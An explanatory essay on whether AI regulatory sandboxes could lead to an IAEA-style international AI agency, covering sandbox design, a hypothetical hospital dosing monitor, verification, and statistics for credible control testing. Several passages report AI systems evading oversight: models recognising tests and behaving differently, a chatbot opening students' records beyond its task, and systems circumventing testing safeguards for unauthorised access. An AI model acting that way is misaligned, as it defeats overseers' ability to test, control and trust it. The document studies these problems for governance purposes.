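# Regulatory sandboxes as a stepping stone to an international AI institution: what controlled testing can and cannot establish

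## What a regulatory sandbox is and what the IAEA does

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited trial of a product or practice under a regulator's supervision. The regulator and the participant agree beforehand on the scope and limits of the test, and the regulator often relaxes some rules during the trial. Financial regulators ran the early sandboxes. Governments now also use them for medical software, delivery robots, data sharing and artificial intelligence (AI).

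The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the intergovernmental body in Vienna that promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Since 2023, politicians and heads of AI companies have proposed a similar agency for AI. The founders of such an agency would need to know which AI controls work. An AI control is a measure meant to keep an AI system within set limits, such as monitoring, restricted access or shutdown. Some people hope that states could test these controls in regulatory sandboxes, first alone and then jointly, as a step towards an agency. Whether this would work depends on what a sandbox result proves, who is convinced by it, and how long it stays true.

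Financial regulators borrowed the term "sandbox" from programmers, who use it for an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025), a think tank's survey of these schemes. A regulatory sandbox, however, is a legal arrangement, and the product being tested may well be used by real customers or patients.

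### Origin and spread

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, started the first formal regulatory sandbox. Its 2015 report to the Treasury, *Regulatory sandbox*, proposed a "safe space" in which firms could test new services without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences. Applications opened in June 2016, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*. By the end of the first year, the FCA had received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 firms had gone on to test, according to Finextra's *FCA issues sandbox progress report*. The FCA's aims were commercial as well as protective. It wanted more competition, and expected sandboxes to bring products to market sooner and help young firms raise money.

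The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) gives the latest count: 263 sandboxes in 93 countries as of 2 July 2026, including 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries. In January 2025 the Initiative had counted 66 sandboxes related to data, AI or technology, 31 of them national AI sandboxes, excluding the many for financial technology. Comparing the two counts overstates the growth. Only 21 of the 90 AI sandboxes opened after 2024, and most of the rest of the increase comes from older schemes that the researchers had not counted before. The newer list also includes general technology trials that cover AI among other technologies, and some schemes whose organisers never called them sandboxes. Its oldest entry is a cloud computing platform that the US Food and Drug Administration launched in 2015.

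The Datasphere Initiative also sorts the 90 sandboxes by purpose. The 49 regulatory sandboxes are meant to show how existing rules apply or what new ones should require. The 23 operational sandboxes give participants data, software or computing infrastructure so that they can test whether something works technically. Australia's Consumer Data Right Sandbox, where companies try out their data-sharing software, is one example. The other 18 are hybrids, so about a quarter of the 90 are not mainly about regulation. Seven of the 90 involve more than one country, but firms from several states can join one programme without any two regulators sharing results or recognising each other's findings.

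### One case from application to exit

A hypothetical hospital wants to use an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to read patients' records and draft medication orders. Because the hospital's managers worry about wrong doses, engineers have built a monitor, a second program that checks each draft against dose limits and known allergies, holds suspicious drafts for a pharmacist, and can cut the agent off from the ordering system. The country's rules don't allow the hospital to use the two programs on patients without a full certificate, so it applies to the medical regulator's sandbox.

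The regulator first needs **legal authority** to run such a trial. According to the *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the surest basis is an experimentation clause, a provision in law that allows temporary exemptions from other rules. Without legal authority, a regulator cannot exempt even a promising product. In 2015, for example, the FCA could not waive any requirement that came from EU law.

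A sandbox also has **entry criteria**. The FCA asked whether the product fell within its field, whether it was new, whether consumers could benefit, whether the firm had prepared adequately and whether it needed a sandbox. The last criterion matters most for the hospital, because if the law already allowed the monitor and the agent on the ward, the managers could simply install them.

The two sides then write a **sandbox plan**, the agreement on aims, methods, limits, safeguards and end date. The FCA looks for clear objectives, parameters and success criteria in an applicant's testing plan. The hospital's plan covers two wards for six months and at most 300 patients, all of whom have consented. A pharmacist signs every order, whatever the monitor does. To pass, the monitor must hold at least 95 of the 100 faulty orders that testers plant in dummy records, and wrongly hold no more than one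 sound order in fifty.

These limits on scale and time are normal. An FCA test generally lasts up to six months, with a restricted number or type of customers. The limits protect people but also narrow what anyone can learn. In 2015, for example, the FCA considered testing only on customers who had given informed consent, but saw that cautious people would opt out and that those who stayed might behave differently because they knew about the test.

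**Regulatory relief** is a waiver, a lighter rule or a promise not to penalise, granted for the length of the trial. The medical regulator waives the certificate for six months and promises no penalties as long as the hospital keeps to the plan. A patient who is harmed can still sue, just as firms remained liable to their customers when the FCA promised not to take enforcement action. Accounts differ on how central relief is to a sandbox. The OECD wrote in 2023 that participating firms obtain a waiver from specific legal provisions. The FCA said in its 2022 guide for applicants that its sandbox was not exempt from regulation and offered no bespoke rules, though waivers were among its tools. Some participants get only advice on how the existing law applies to them.

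During the trial the regulator **supervises**. An FCA case officer follows each firm, and in 2015 the FCA proposed reserving the right to close a trial. At the hospital, outside testers find in the ninth week that the monitor lets faulty orders through whenever the dose appears in millilitres. The regulator halts the trial and the engineers repair the monitor. The testers then plant another hundred faulty orders, and the monitor holds back 97 of them.

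The trial ends with an **exit report**, the regulator's written account of what was tested and found. Here it lists the versions of the agent and the monitor and includes the failure in week nine. In the FCA's scheme, by contrast, the firm writes the final report and the regulator reviews it, while the EU's AI Act requires the authority to write one. The difference matters a lot to an outsider who wants to rely on the result, since a firm that hopes to sell its product has little reason to dwell on a failure like the one in week nine. After the report, the regulator may certify the monitor, order another trial, propose a change in the rule, or take no further action.

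Errors at the hospital may have fallen because everyone on the two wards was paying attention. The regulator can only tell by looking at a comparison group of similar wards outside the trial. The trial also leaves open whether the result transfers to other conditions, such as a children's ward or next year's version of the agent.

A state runs a trial like this through one authority or several. The participants are usually companies, but public bodies join too. The French data protection authority selected eight projects on AI in public services for one of its sandboxes. Outside testers take part less often. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot brought together 17 organisations that deploy AI, from nine countries, and 16 specialist testing firms, according to the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*. Some companies also supply the computing platform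 for a state's sandbox or host trials of their own. A company's own trial is not a regulatory sandbox in the sense used here if no regulator supervises it.

### What is not a regulatory sandbox

The OECD acknowledges that "regulatory sandbox" has no universally accepted definition, and officials use several related terms loosely. The hospital's monitor could go through all of the following without entering a regulatory sandbox.

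| Activity | What it is for | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Software sandbox | Containing a program's effects | Engineers run the agent on a sealed computer with copied records |
| Testbed | Developing and testing technology in a dedicated facility | The monitor runs in a mock ward with simulated patients |
| Pilot project | Learning whether a wider rollout makes sense, under the ordinary rules | Managers try an already certified monitor on one ward |
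| Conformity assessment | Deciding whether a product meets fixed requirements | An assessor checks the monitor against a standard and grants or refuses a certificate |
| Laboratory evaluation | Measuring performance on chosen tasks, away from users | Researchers feed the monitor 10,000 old orders and count its mistakes |

People most often confuse sandboxes with testbeds. The European Commission's *Regulatory learning in the EU* (2023) distinguishes them by their link to regulation. A testbed has no direct link, though its staff may give some advice on rules. EU rules on sandboxes for cross-border public services make a similar distinction: a sandbox needs an open regulatory question, and a trial that needs only technical experiments belongs in a testbed or an innovation lab. A conformity assessment differs from a sandbox because its requirements are already settled. The medical regulator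 in the invented case does not yet know what a good monitor must do, and the trial is partly meant to find out.

### Testing a control

Most sandbox trials test products, and the regulator wants to know whether they are useful and whether they harm customers. Tests of an AI control are narrower. They check whether the control detects the AI system doing something it should not, whether it responds in time, and how much ordinary work it disrupts.

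In an example from the FCA's 2015 report, a firm offers automated investment advice to a limited number of consumers, and human advisers review each piece of advice before any transaction goes through. This trial tests the algorithm, with human review as the safeguard. Testing the safeguard would instead mean measuring how many bad recommendations the reviewers let pass and whether they still read carefully in the fifth month.

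A trial can go very well for the product and leave the control almost untested. Suppose the hospital's agent makes a dangerous error in one order out of 1,000, and the trial covers 2,000 orders. The regulator should expect about two errors. If there are two, a monitor that catches only half of all errors has a one in four chance of catching both, giving it a perfect record. The testers in the invented case therefore plant faulty orders instead of waiting for them. It is also harder to test a control against deliberate evasion, such as by a user who looks for gaps or an AI system that has found a way round it, than against accidental errors.

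In the OECD's standard case, an innovator approaches the regulator with a product that the rules obstruct. The OECD's toolkit also describes trials that a regulator starts to test a new rule or a way of enforcing it, and for which it must then find volunteers. Trials of AI controls will often be of this second kind, because a company gains less from proving that the controls on its AI system work than from selling the system.

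Governments already do a good deal of testing outside sandboxes on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The best-known government bodies that do this, called AI security institutes, are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. They often test models before release, by agreement with the developer. Their work is mostly laboratory evaluation, in which staff set a model tasks in hacking or biology, or try to break its safeguards. Neither institute is a regulator, so neither can waive a rule or forbid a release. Unlike a dosing monitor, a frontier model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem called evaluation awareness.

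### What the IAEA does

The IAEA began work in 1957 under a statute that its founding states had negotiated the year before. It promotes nuclear technology by helping states use it for electricity, cancer treatment and farming. It also publishes safety standards, which most states adopt by choice. People who propose an "IAEA for AI" have the agency's safeguards in mind. These are the accounting, monitoring and inspections it uses to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons.

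The agency's statute allows it to apply safeguards, but its inspectors can enter a state's buildings only under an agreement that the state has signed. Most states signed one because the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The five nuclear powers under the treaty (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) have no such duty, and the agency inspects only what they offer. The agency cannot compel a state to comply. When it finds that a state has broken its agreement, its 35-member Board of Governors reports the case to the UN Security Council.

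The IAEA's daily work resembles an audit. A state declares what nuclear material it holds and where. For each facility, the stock at the start of a period, plus what arrived, minus what left, should equal the stock at the end, within measurement error. Inspectors check the books, weigh and sample the material, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They know roughly how small a loss matters because physicists can estimate how much material a bomb needs. For plutonium, the agency uses a figure of eight kilograms.

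This is verification, which means checking whether a party keeps to an agreed rule. It begins from what the state has declared, so its best-known weakness is undeclared activity, meaning relevant work that a state or company has not reported to those who verify. Such work creates no discrepancy in the declared records because it was never entered in them. Partly for this reason, many states have since accepted an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access. A sandbox regulator seldom meets the problem in this form, because the hospital applied to be watched, on two wards, for six months. A state under safeguards may have something to hide, and the inspectors must come back every year.

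An international AI body could assess how well states regulate AI companies instead of inspecting the companies itself. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits states' oversight of aviation safety and leaves the airlines to national regulators. Some researchers have proposed a similar arrangement for AI, called jurisdictional certification, in which an international body would judge whether a state's regulation is adequate.

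## The proposed path from national sandboxes to an international agency

Nobody appears to have published the whole argument that leads from a national sandbox to an international AI agency. Regulators have written about what they learn from trials, researchers about how states could align their rules, and politicians about the agency itself. Joined together, these parts make an argument in five steps:

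1. A supervised trial shows whether an AI control works.
2. Outsiders can trust the result.
3. States that test in the same way can accept one another's results.
4. Results that many states accept become common standards.
5. States then give an international body authority to check who complies.

### What would support or refute each step

Step 1 is a causal claim. The hospital monitor's record of catching 97 of 100 errors would support the claim if the monitor did about as well on errors its engineers had never seen, and if comparison wards without a monitor let more errors through. A sharp drop in its catch rate under deliberate evasion, or on another ward, would count against the claim.

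Step 2 depends on how much outsiders get to see. *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, by the AI auditor Anna August (2026), describes a university that hired her to review a chatbot for general questions about the academic calendar. She found that it had opened students' personal records. The engineers had seen this in the access logs and fixed it, but they hadn't recorded it, and no rule required them to. A foreign regulator reading the university's paperwork would have found nothing wrong. Evidence for step 2 is stronger when independent testers with full access repeat a trial using their own test cases and get about the same result, and weaker when failures come to light that the exit report left out.

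For step 3, suppose that regulators in two countries each plant 100 faulty orders, and that the monitor's true catch rate is 95%. Chance alone will typically move each count by about two either way. Counts of 97 and 93 therefore agree well enough, while 97 and 80 would mean that the tests, the wards or the two installations differ materially. Even close agreement does not oblige a regulator to accept a foreign result, since a regulator who relies on one is accountable if a patient at home is harmed. The best evidence that step 3 has worked would be a regulator dropping a test because a colleague abroad has already done it. Step 3 has failed if regulators attend joint exercises and then repeat everything at home.

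Some evidence for step 4 already exists, at least within single states. *How different jurisdictions approach AI regulatory sandboxes*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, reports that regulators have changed rules after sandbox trials suggested that the rules hampered innovation without helping consumers. Those changes loosened rules, whereas a standard for AI controls would usually add one. Genetic engineering may be a better precedent. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (Kulothungan, Mohan and Gupta, 2025) recounts how leading biologists voluntarily paused some experiments in the 1970s and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 to write safety guidelines. Laboratories worldwide later adopted the containment procedures, so many already complied when governments made formal rules. However, the biologists agreed on these precautions without first running supervised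 trials. States could also accept the same test results and still disagree about the pass mark. If a monitor catches 97 of 100 errors, for example, they could disagree about whether the law should require 95 or 99. Step 4 fails if states set very different pass marks.

Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4, because states could agree on standards without agreeing to monitoring. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) treats harmonising regulation and monitoring compliance as separate objectives, with separate reasons. A state may want common rules just to reduce friction at borders, while monitoring becomes useful when states have an incentive to undercut each other's commitments. The case for step 5 would be stronger if states that had run joint trials went on to sign inspection agreements, and if the negotiators' records showed that the trials had changed their minds. It would be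 weaker if joint trials led to no agreement, or if states founded agencies without any trials.

### Belfield's phased route

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, comes closest to describing the whole path in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He proposes an International AI Agency that would set standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. His path starts with binding national rules for the few companies that train frontier models, rather than with regulatory sandboxes.

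Those rules would apply above a threshold of computing power, which several governments had set at around 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations for a single training run. Belfield would prefer to regulate dangerous capabilities directly, but developers often discover these only after training, while they can estimate the computing power beforehand. He expects each national regime to grow in four phases:

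- Companies notify the government before a large training run, then submit a risk assessment, and eventually may need approval.
- They protect their models better against theft. In 2024, by Belfield's account, no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company can probably stop cybercrime groups and insiders.
- Operators of the largest data centres send auditors anonymised usage reports. An auditor could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't reply in time, it may be busy with a training run that nobody reported. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, and nothing about what it is computing.
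- Independent bodies test finished models, and regulators can hold back a release until the tests show that the model is acceptably safe.

The international agency would then grow out of cooperation between these national regimes, in five more phases.

| Belfield's phase | What happens | Nearest step in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First frontier evaluations | AI security institutes test a new generation of models and share what they find | 1 and 2 |
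| 2. A network of institutes | Institutes exchange data and staff, test models together and divide up research | 2 and 3 |
| 3. Safeguards through AI summits | Governments agree on risk thresholds and align their national rules | 4 |
| 4. Monitoring of compliance | Staff compare companies' published policies with the rules and with independent findings, and try out remote monitoring of chips | 5 |
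| 5. Trial data centre audits | Inspectors visit the largest data centres | 5 |

The trial audits in the last phase would test a method of inspection, whereas a sandbox for AI controls would test the controls themselves. Inspectors might pick chips or racks at random and check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. Belfield treats these inspections as a distant goal and keeps them narrow partly to protect trade secrets. The IAEA's first safeguards guidelines covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The model agreement for its main inspection system dates from the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency opened. The five-step path roughly reverses this order.

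To get states to join, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. He doesn't expect good test results to persuade them. A handful of countries control the supply chain, and chips go out of date within a few years, so a state that lost access would soon fall behind. Belfield admits that the agreement would encourage smuggling and might look unfair to non-members and hostile to China. He thinks the agency is more likely to consist of US allies, without China. Such an agency could harmonise its members' rules but couldn't give them much information about what Chinese laboratories were doing.

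Some of Belfield's starting conditions have changed. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the measures that used the computing threshold. The scheme also depends on frontier training still needing enormous, visible data centres. Belfield acknowledges that much more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, would weaken the case for the scheme.

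### Other starting points

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US version of the early steps in July 2026. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, he wants a standards body, funded by the AI companies and backed by the US government, to test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment protocol had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass it to enter the US market. The trial period resembles a sandbox in that it would test the regulator's method as well as the product. Hassabis would apply the standard to foreign models too, but didn't explain how a US body would get Chinese developers to take part.

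Gabriel Accascina, a former manager at the UN Development Programme, would start at the UN instead. He proposes a small evaluation unit built from the UN's existing staff and facilities. Companies would extend to it the voluntary testing agreements they have with the British and US institutes, giving the other 191 UN members some of the assurance that those two governments now have. The unit would give outsiders their own testers, which step 2 badly needs, but it would depend on companies' consent and have no power over a release.

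A third approach relies on market access. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argue that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members should admit AI products to their combined markets only after common safety tests and independent audits, according to *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), PYMNTS's summary of their commentary. They also want these governments to share testing facilities and incident-reporting systems. Access to the combined markets would give companies a commercial reason to accept the tests, even if their own governments required none.

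Others would begin with a treaty. In 2023 The Elders, a group of former political leaders, encouraged governments to ask the UN's International Law Commission to draft a treaty establishing an AI safety agency. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a more detailed design, suggests leaving low-risk AI to individual states, licensing riskier systems under common standards, and confining very high-risk development to an international joint laboratory. A council would make the political decisions, and an agency would set and monitor standards. Under either plan, states would decide on the agency's authority before they had much evidence from shared trials.

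### Sandboxes under several regulators

A jointly supervised sandbox would be the most direct test of step 3. In the hospital case, the medical regulators of two countries would sign one sandbox plan, run the monitor on wards in both countries, and publish one exit report. They would have to agree beforehand on who could halt the trial in week nine, whose law covered an injured patient, and whether one country's staff could read the other's records. If the two regulators drew different conclusions from the same data, they would learn early that mutual acceptance is harder than expected.

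Existing schemes only partly do this. In the Datasphere Initiative's count of January 2025, 59 sandboxes were national, and the other seven included municipal, state-level, regional and global schemes. The payments company Mastercard took part in a Singapore sandbox for privacy technology in 2023, according to IAPP's *Singapore offers potential blueprint for AI sandbox initiatives*. The sandbox was national, but Mastercard used it to explore how several countries could share information using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them. According to the same article, Singapore's use of established US and international standards lets firms apply the same controls in several countries. In that case, common standards helped make a national trial useful abroad, so steps 3 and 4 may partly run in the opposite order.

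The EU offers the best conditions for joint supervision because its members share one AI law. The AI Act requires each member state to set up or join at least one AI sandbox, and EU bodies coordinate the work. Even so, *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that researchers have found problems with the design and timing of the national sandboxes and with fragmentation between them. Critics also doubt their effectiveness, according to *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Joint supervision would be harder for states that don't share an AI law.

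Joint work between governments that test frontier models has so far consisted of laboratory evaluation. Under a 2024 agreement that Belfield cites, the British and US institutes planned to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and to exchange staff. Testing a public model avoids the hardest question, which is whether one state would let another's officials examine an unreleased one.

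### Reasons to start small, and objections

National trials let regulators learn before they commit themselves. The OECD notes that some governments use sandboxes to find gaps in existing rules before they write formal ones. A regulator who has watched a monitor fail on doses in millilitres will write a better rule than one who has only read the manufacturer's description. National trials also keep secrets within the country. As Accascina concedes, neither the United States nor China shows much willingness to open its laboratories to a multilateral body, but a company may let its own government's testers in.

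None of this requires a treaty, and little is lost if the agency is never created. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, makes a similar case for US policy in general, favouring measures that have little downside, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks don't appear. These include developing technology to verify agreements between parties that distrust each other, and keeping open the option of international cooperation. A sandbox that tested verification technology would fit the paper's criteria well.

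These advantages conflict, though. A home regulator may learn a great deal from a trial that reveals nothing to foreigners, while a rival government is given no reason to believe the result. Secrecy makes step 1 easier but step 2 harder. A state that wants others to rely on its tests eventually has to show them more than an exit report.

Critics also worry that voluntary schemes will replace binding rules. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called companies' voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). He was not writing about sandboxes, but a government under pressure can point to a sandbox as proof that it is acting, and a company that enjoys regulatory relief has reason to prolong the trial. Hassabis's plan shows how this could happen. If the companies fund the body that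 tests them, and their models become subject to binding rules only once someone declares the protocol robust, then when those rules take effect depends on who makes that judgement and by what date. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists industry capture and the slowness of diplomacy compared with AI development among the risks for any international AI institution. It also cites a proposal for the United States and China to negotiate an initial agency by 2028, which leaves little time for a long sequence of six-month trials.

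A more basic objection to step 5 is that it is a political choice, which no test result compels governments to make. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that states can constrain frontier development in ways that auditors can verify. If they are right, an agency could do its job, but governments might still not want one. According to the Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), Washington fears that binding limits would weaken American firms while China advances, and Beijing has strategic reasons to resist rules written elsewhere. Better evidence about a monitor's catch rate would not remove either concern.

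Governments have also founded international bodies quickly when they wanted to. A former OECD chief of staff, writing in IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, recalls that they created the International Energy Agency after the oil shocks of the 1970s and the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. She argues that in such crises governments concentrated on the problem and on what a new body had to do. On this view, crises move states to act more than successful trials do. Trials may also matter in a smaller way, by giving officials a tested method to adopt once politicians have decided.

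### The call for an agency in late 2026

The political campaign for an agency gained strength after tests had gone wrong. On 21 September 2026, Finland's President Alexander Stubb and Norway's Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint appeal at the UN. The President of the Republic of Finland published it as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The appeal refers to recent cases in which AI systems circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI models cross certain capability thresholds.

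The appeal does not mention sandboxes or the IAEA. Støre made the comparison with the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them, and that the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the appeal and urged states to explore such an institution, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). PYMNTS counted more than 30 leaders who had endorsed the appeal by the end of October.

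Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate, had already made the case in a TIME essay four days before the launch. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed dangers from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. Robinson and her colleagues in The Elders had called for an international AI safety body in May 2023, and she reaffirmed that call in 2024.

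In July 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called in the Financial Times for an international forum led by the United States, TechCentral reported. Such a forum would differ from an agency in which all states have a say. In September he briefed the UN Security Council with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to the account that accompanies Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for stricter AI rules. Common testing standards would correspond to step 4. The day before the briefing, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

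Talks between the United States and China have followed a separate course. In November 2024 the two governments agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, officials were discussing financial stability and misuse by malign actors, according to *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), a Korea Times opinion piece that urged them to discuss loss of control as well. After the summit the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). An incident channel lets one side report or ask about an accident but gives nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. The two governments could, however, use the dialogue to discuss how they test.

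The appeal will also need new support inside the UN, because Guterres is stepping down after ten years. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of his successor as critical for the UN's work on AI. LaForge and Orr want middle powers to prepare a common safety agenda, with clear limits on frontier development, for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

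## What makes a sandbox test credible

The first step from national trials to an international agency is a trial that shows an AI control works and produces a result outsiders can trust. Both depend on the trial's design. A sandbox gives the regulator a small sample of what a control does, so anyone who relies on the result is drawing conclusions about untested cases. Some of those conclusions need far more evidence than others.

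### Four claims

After the repair in week nine, the hospital's monitor held back 97 of the 100 faulty orders that testers had planted. The hospital's managers, the medical regulator or a colleague abroad might use that result to support any of four claims.

| Claim | At the hospital | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The control worked in this trial | The monitor caught enough faulty orders on two wards | An accurate count, a pass mark set in advance, and logs that show the reason for each hold |
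| It would work in other settings | It would do as well on a children's ward | Trials on varied wards, or good reasons to think that other wards resemble these two |
| It would work against someone, or a model, trying to defeat it | It would stop a user or an agent that looks for gaps | Repeated attacks by testers who have shown that they can find known flaws |
| Nothing relevant exists outside the trial | No other ward runs an agent without a monitor | A complete list of systems, and the power to search for unlisted ones |

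Even the claim about the two wards is weaker than it looks. With three misses in 100, the true miss rate could be as high as 7.6% at the usual 95% level of confidence. A monitor that catches only 90% of faulty orders has about a 6% chance of reaching the pass mark of 95. The count could also include orders the monitor did not catch. If an overloaded server froze every order during the hour in which the testers planted most of the faulty ones, the monitor would get the credit, and only the system's logs would reveal the mistake. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that in AI testing generally, outcome scores alone cannot show whether the measurement worked.

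A test result transfers only if the setting of the test is connected in some way to the setting of use, as *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) explains. That connection can break when the population changes or when people record information differently. Open-ended conversations with a language model are especially hard to sample because what users type depends partly on what the model has just written. Testers therefore have to say which users and tasks their sample represents, and why.

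*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives criteria for judging whether a finding will hold in real use. Testers should cover several models, approximate real conditions, try more than one way of prompting, and check whether small changes in the set-up alter the result. As an example of a test that falls short, the paper describes using only isolated subtasks, and never the whole sequence, to judge whether an AI system could copy itself and keep running on its own.

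An attacker chooses the orders on which the monitor is weakest, so the monitor's average performance on ordinary orders matters little against deliberate attack. Regulators can hire a red team, testers who play the attacker, but a failed attack may only show that the team was unskilled. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a failed attack supports the conclusion that a control is sound. If a team defeats 90% of weak controls and 10% of sound ones, one failed attack multiplies the odds that the control is sound by nine. If the team still defeats 90% of weak controls but also defeats 85% of sound ones, five failed attacks together multiply the odds by less than eight. These percentages are illustrations, and a regulator would have to estimate the real ones.

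One way to estimate a red team's chances of finding a flaw is to give it a system with a known one. The hospital can use the old version of the monitor, which let through faulty doses in millilitres. If testers who know nothing of the flaw find it in nine out of ten separate attempts, their failure to break the repaired version is some evidence that it is sound. Each attempt has to start afresh, with different testers. Kaur counts a hundred probes by one expert, each adjusted after the last, as a single trial. The estimate will be too high if the AI system recognises the test and behaves differently.

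Tests inside a sandbox, however many are run, cannot show that nothing relevant is happening outside it. A doctor on a ward outside the trial could be pasting patients' records into a public chatbot without affecting the sandbox results. To rule this out, the regulator would need purchase records, network logs, the right to visit other wards, and a way for staff to report what they have seen, but a sandbox plan normally covers only the system the participant brought to the regulator.

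### The arithmetic of clean runs

A trial without a single failure is reassuring, but the number of runs determines how reassuring it should be. Suppose a control fails with the same probability *p* on every run, independently of the other runs. The chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

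The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than one in twenty such trials would show no failures.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

Seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave this warning in a 1983 medical article, cited in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), and it also applies to AI benchmarks. Kaur calculates that a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of completing a 520-prompt benchmark without a failure.

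At the hospital, if none of 2,000 ordinary orders led to a dangerous one reaching a patient, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 670. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 this way would take 150 such trials, or 75 years on the same two wards. Planting errors can shorten the test. If the agent makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 orders, and the monitor catches all of 300 planted errors, the monitor probably misses fewer than 1% of errors. Multiplying the two rates suggests that a dangerous order would reach a patient at most about once in 100,000 orders. This works only if the planted errors resemble the ones the agent really makes and the regulator knows the agent's error rate.

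Kaur accepts that clean results can be strong evidence about fairly common failures. The number of runs a regulator needs depends on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator initially considers harm rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely, and an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Distinguishing the two rates would then take 915 clean runs. For rates a hundredth as large, it would take about 92,000. Beyond some point, no practical number of prompts is enough, and the regulator needs another kind of evidence, such as a better attack or a physical limit on what the system can reach.

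**Dependent runs** invalidate the bound because they repeat information. Suppose testers create 300 faulty orders by writing 25 variants of each of 12 basic examples. If the monitor treats all variants of an example alike, the test has only 12 independent runs, and the upper bound is 22% instead of 1%. Usually the results for variants are only partly correlated, and a common correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per example and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 orders count as about 88 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 3.3%.

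Testers can also be unclear about what they are counting. Kaur discusses a report by the developer Anthropic on an older model, Claude 2. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so a reader can't work out how often a user would receive one.

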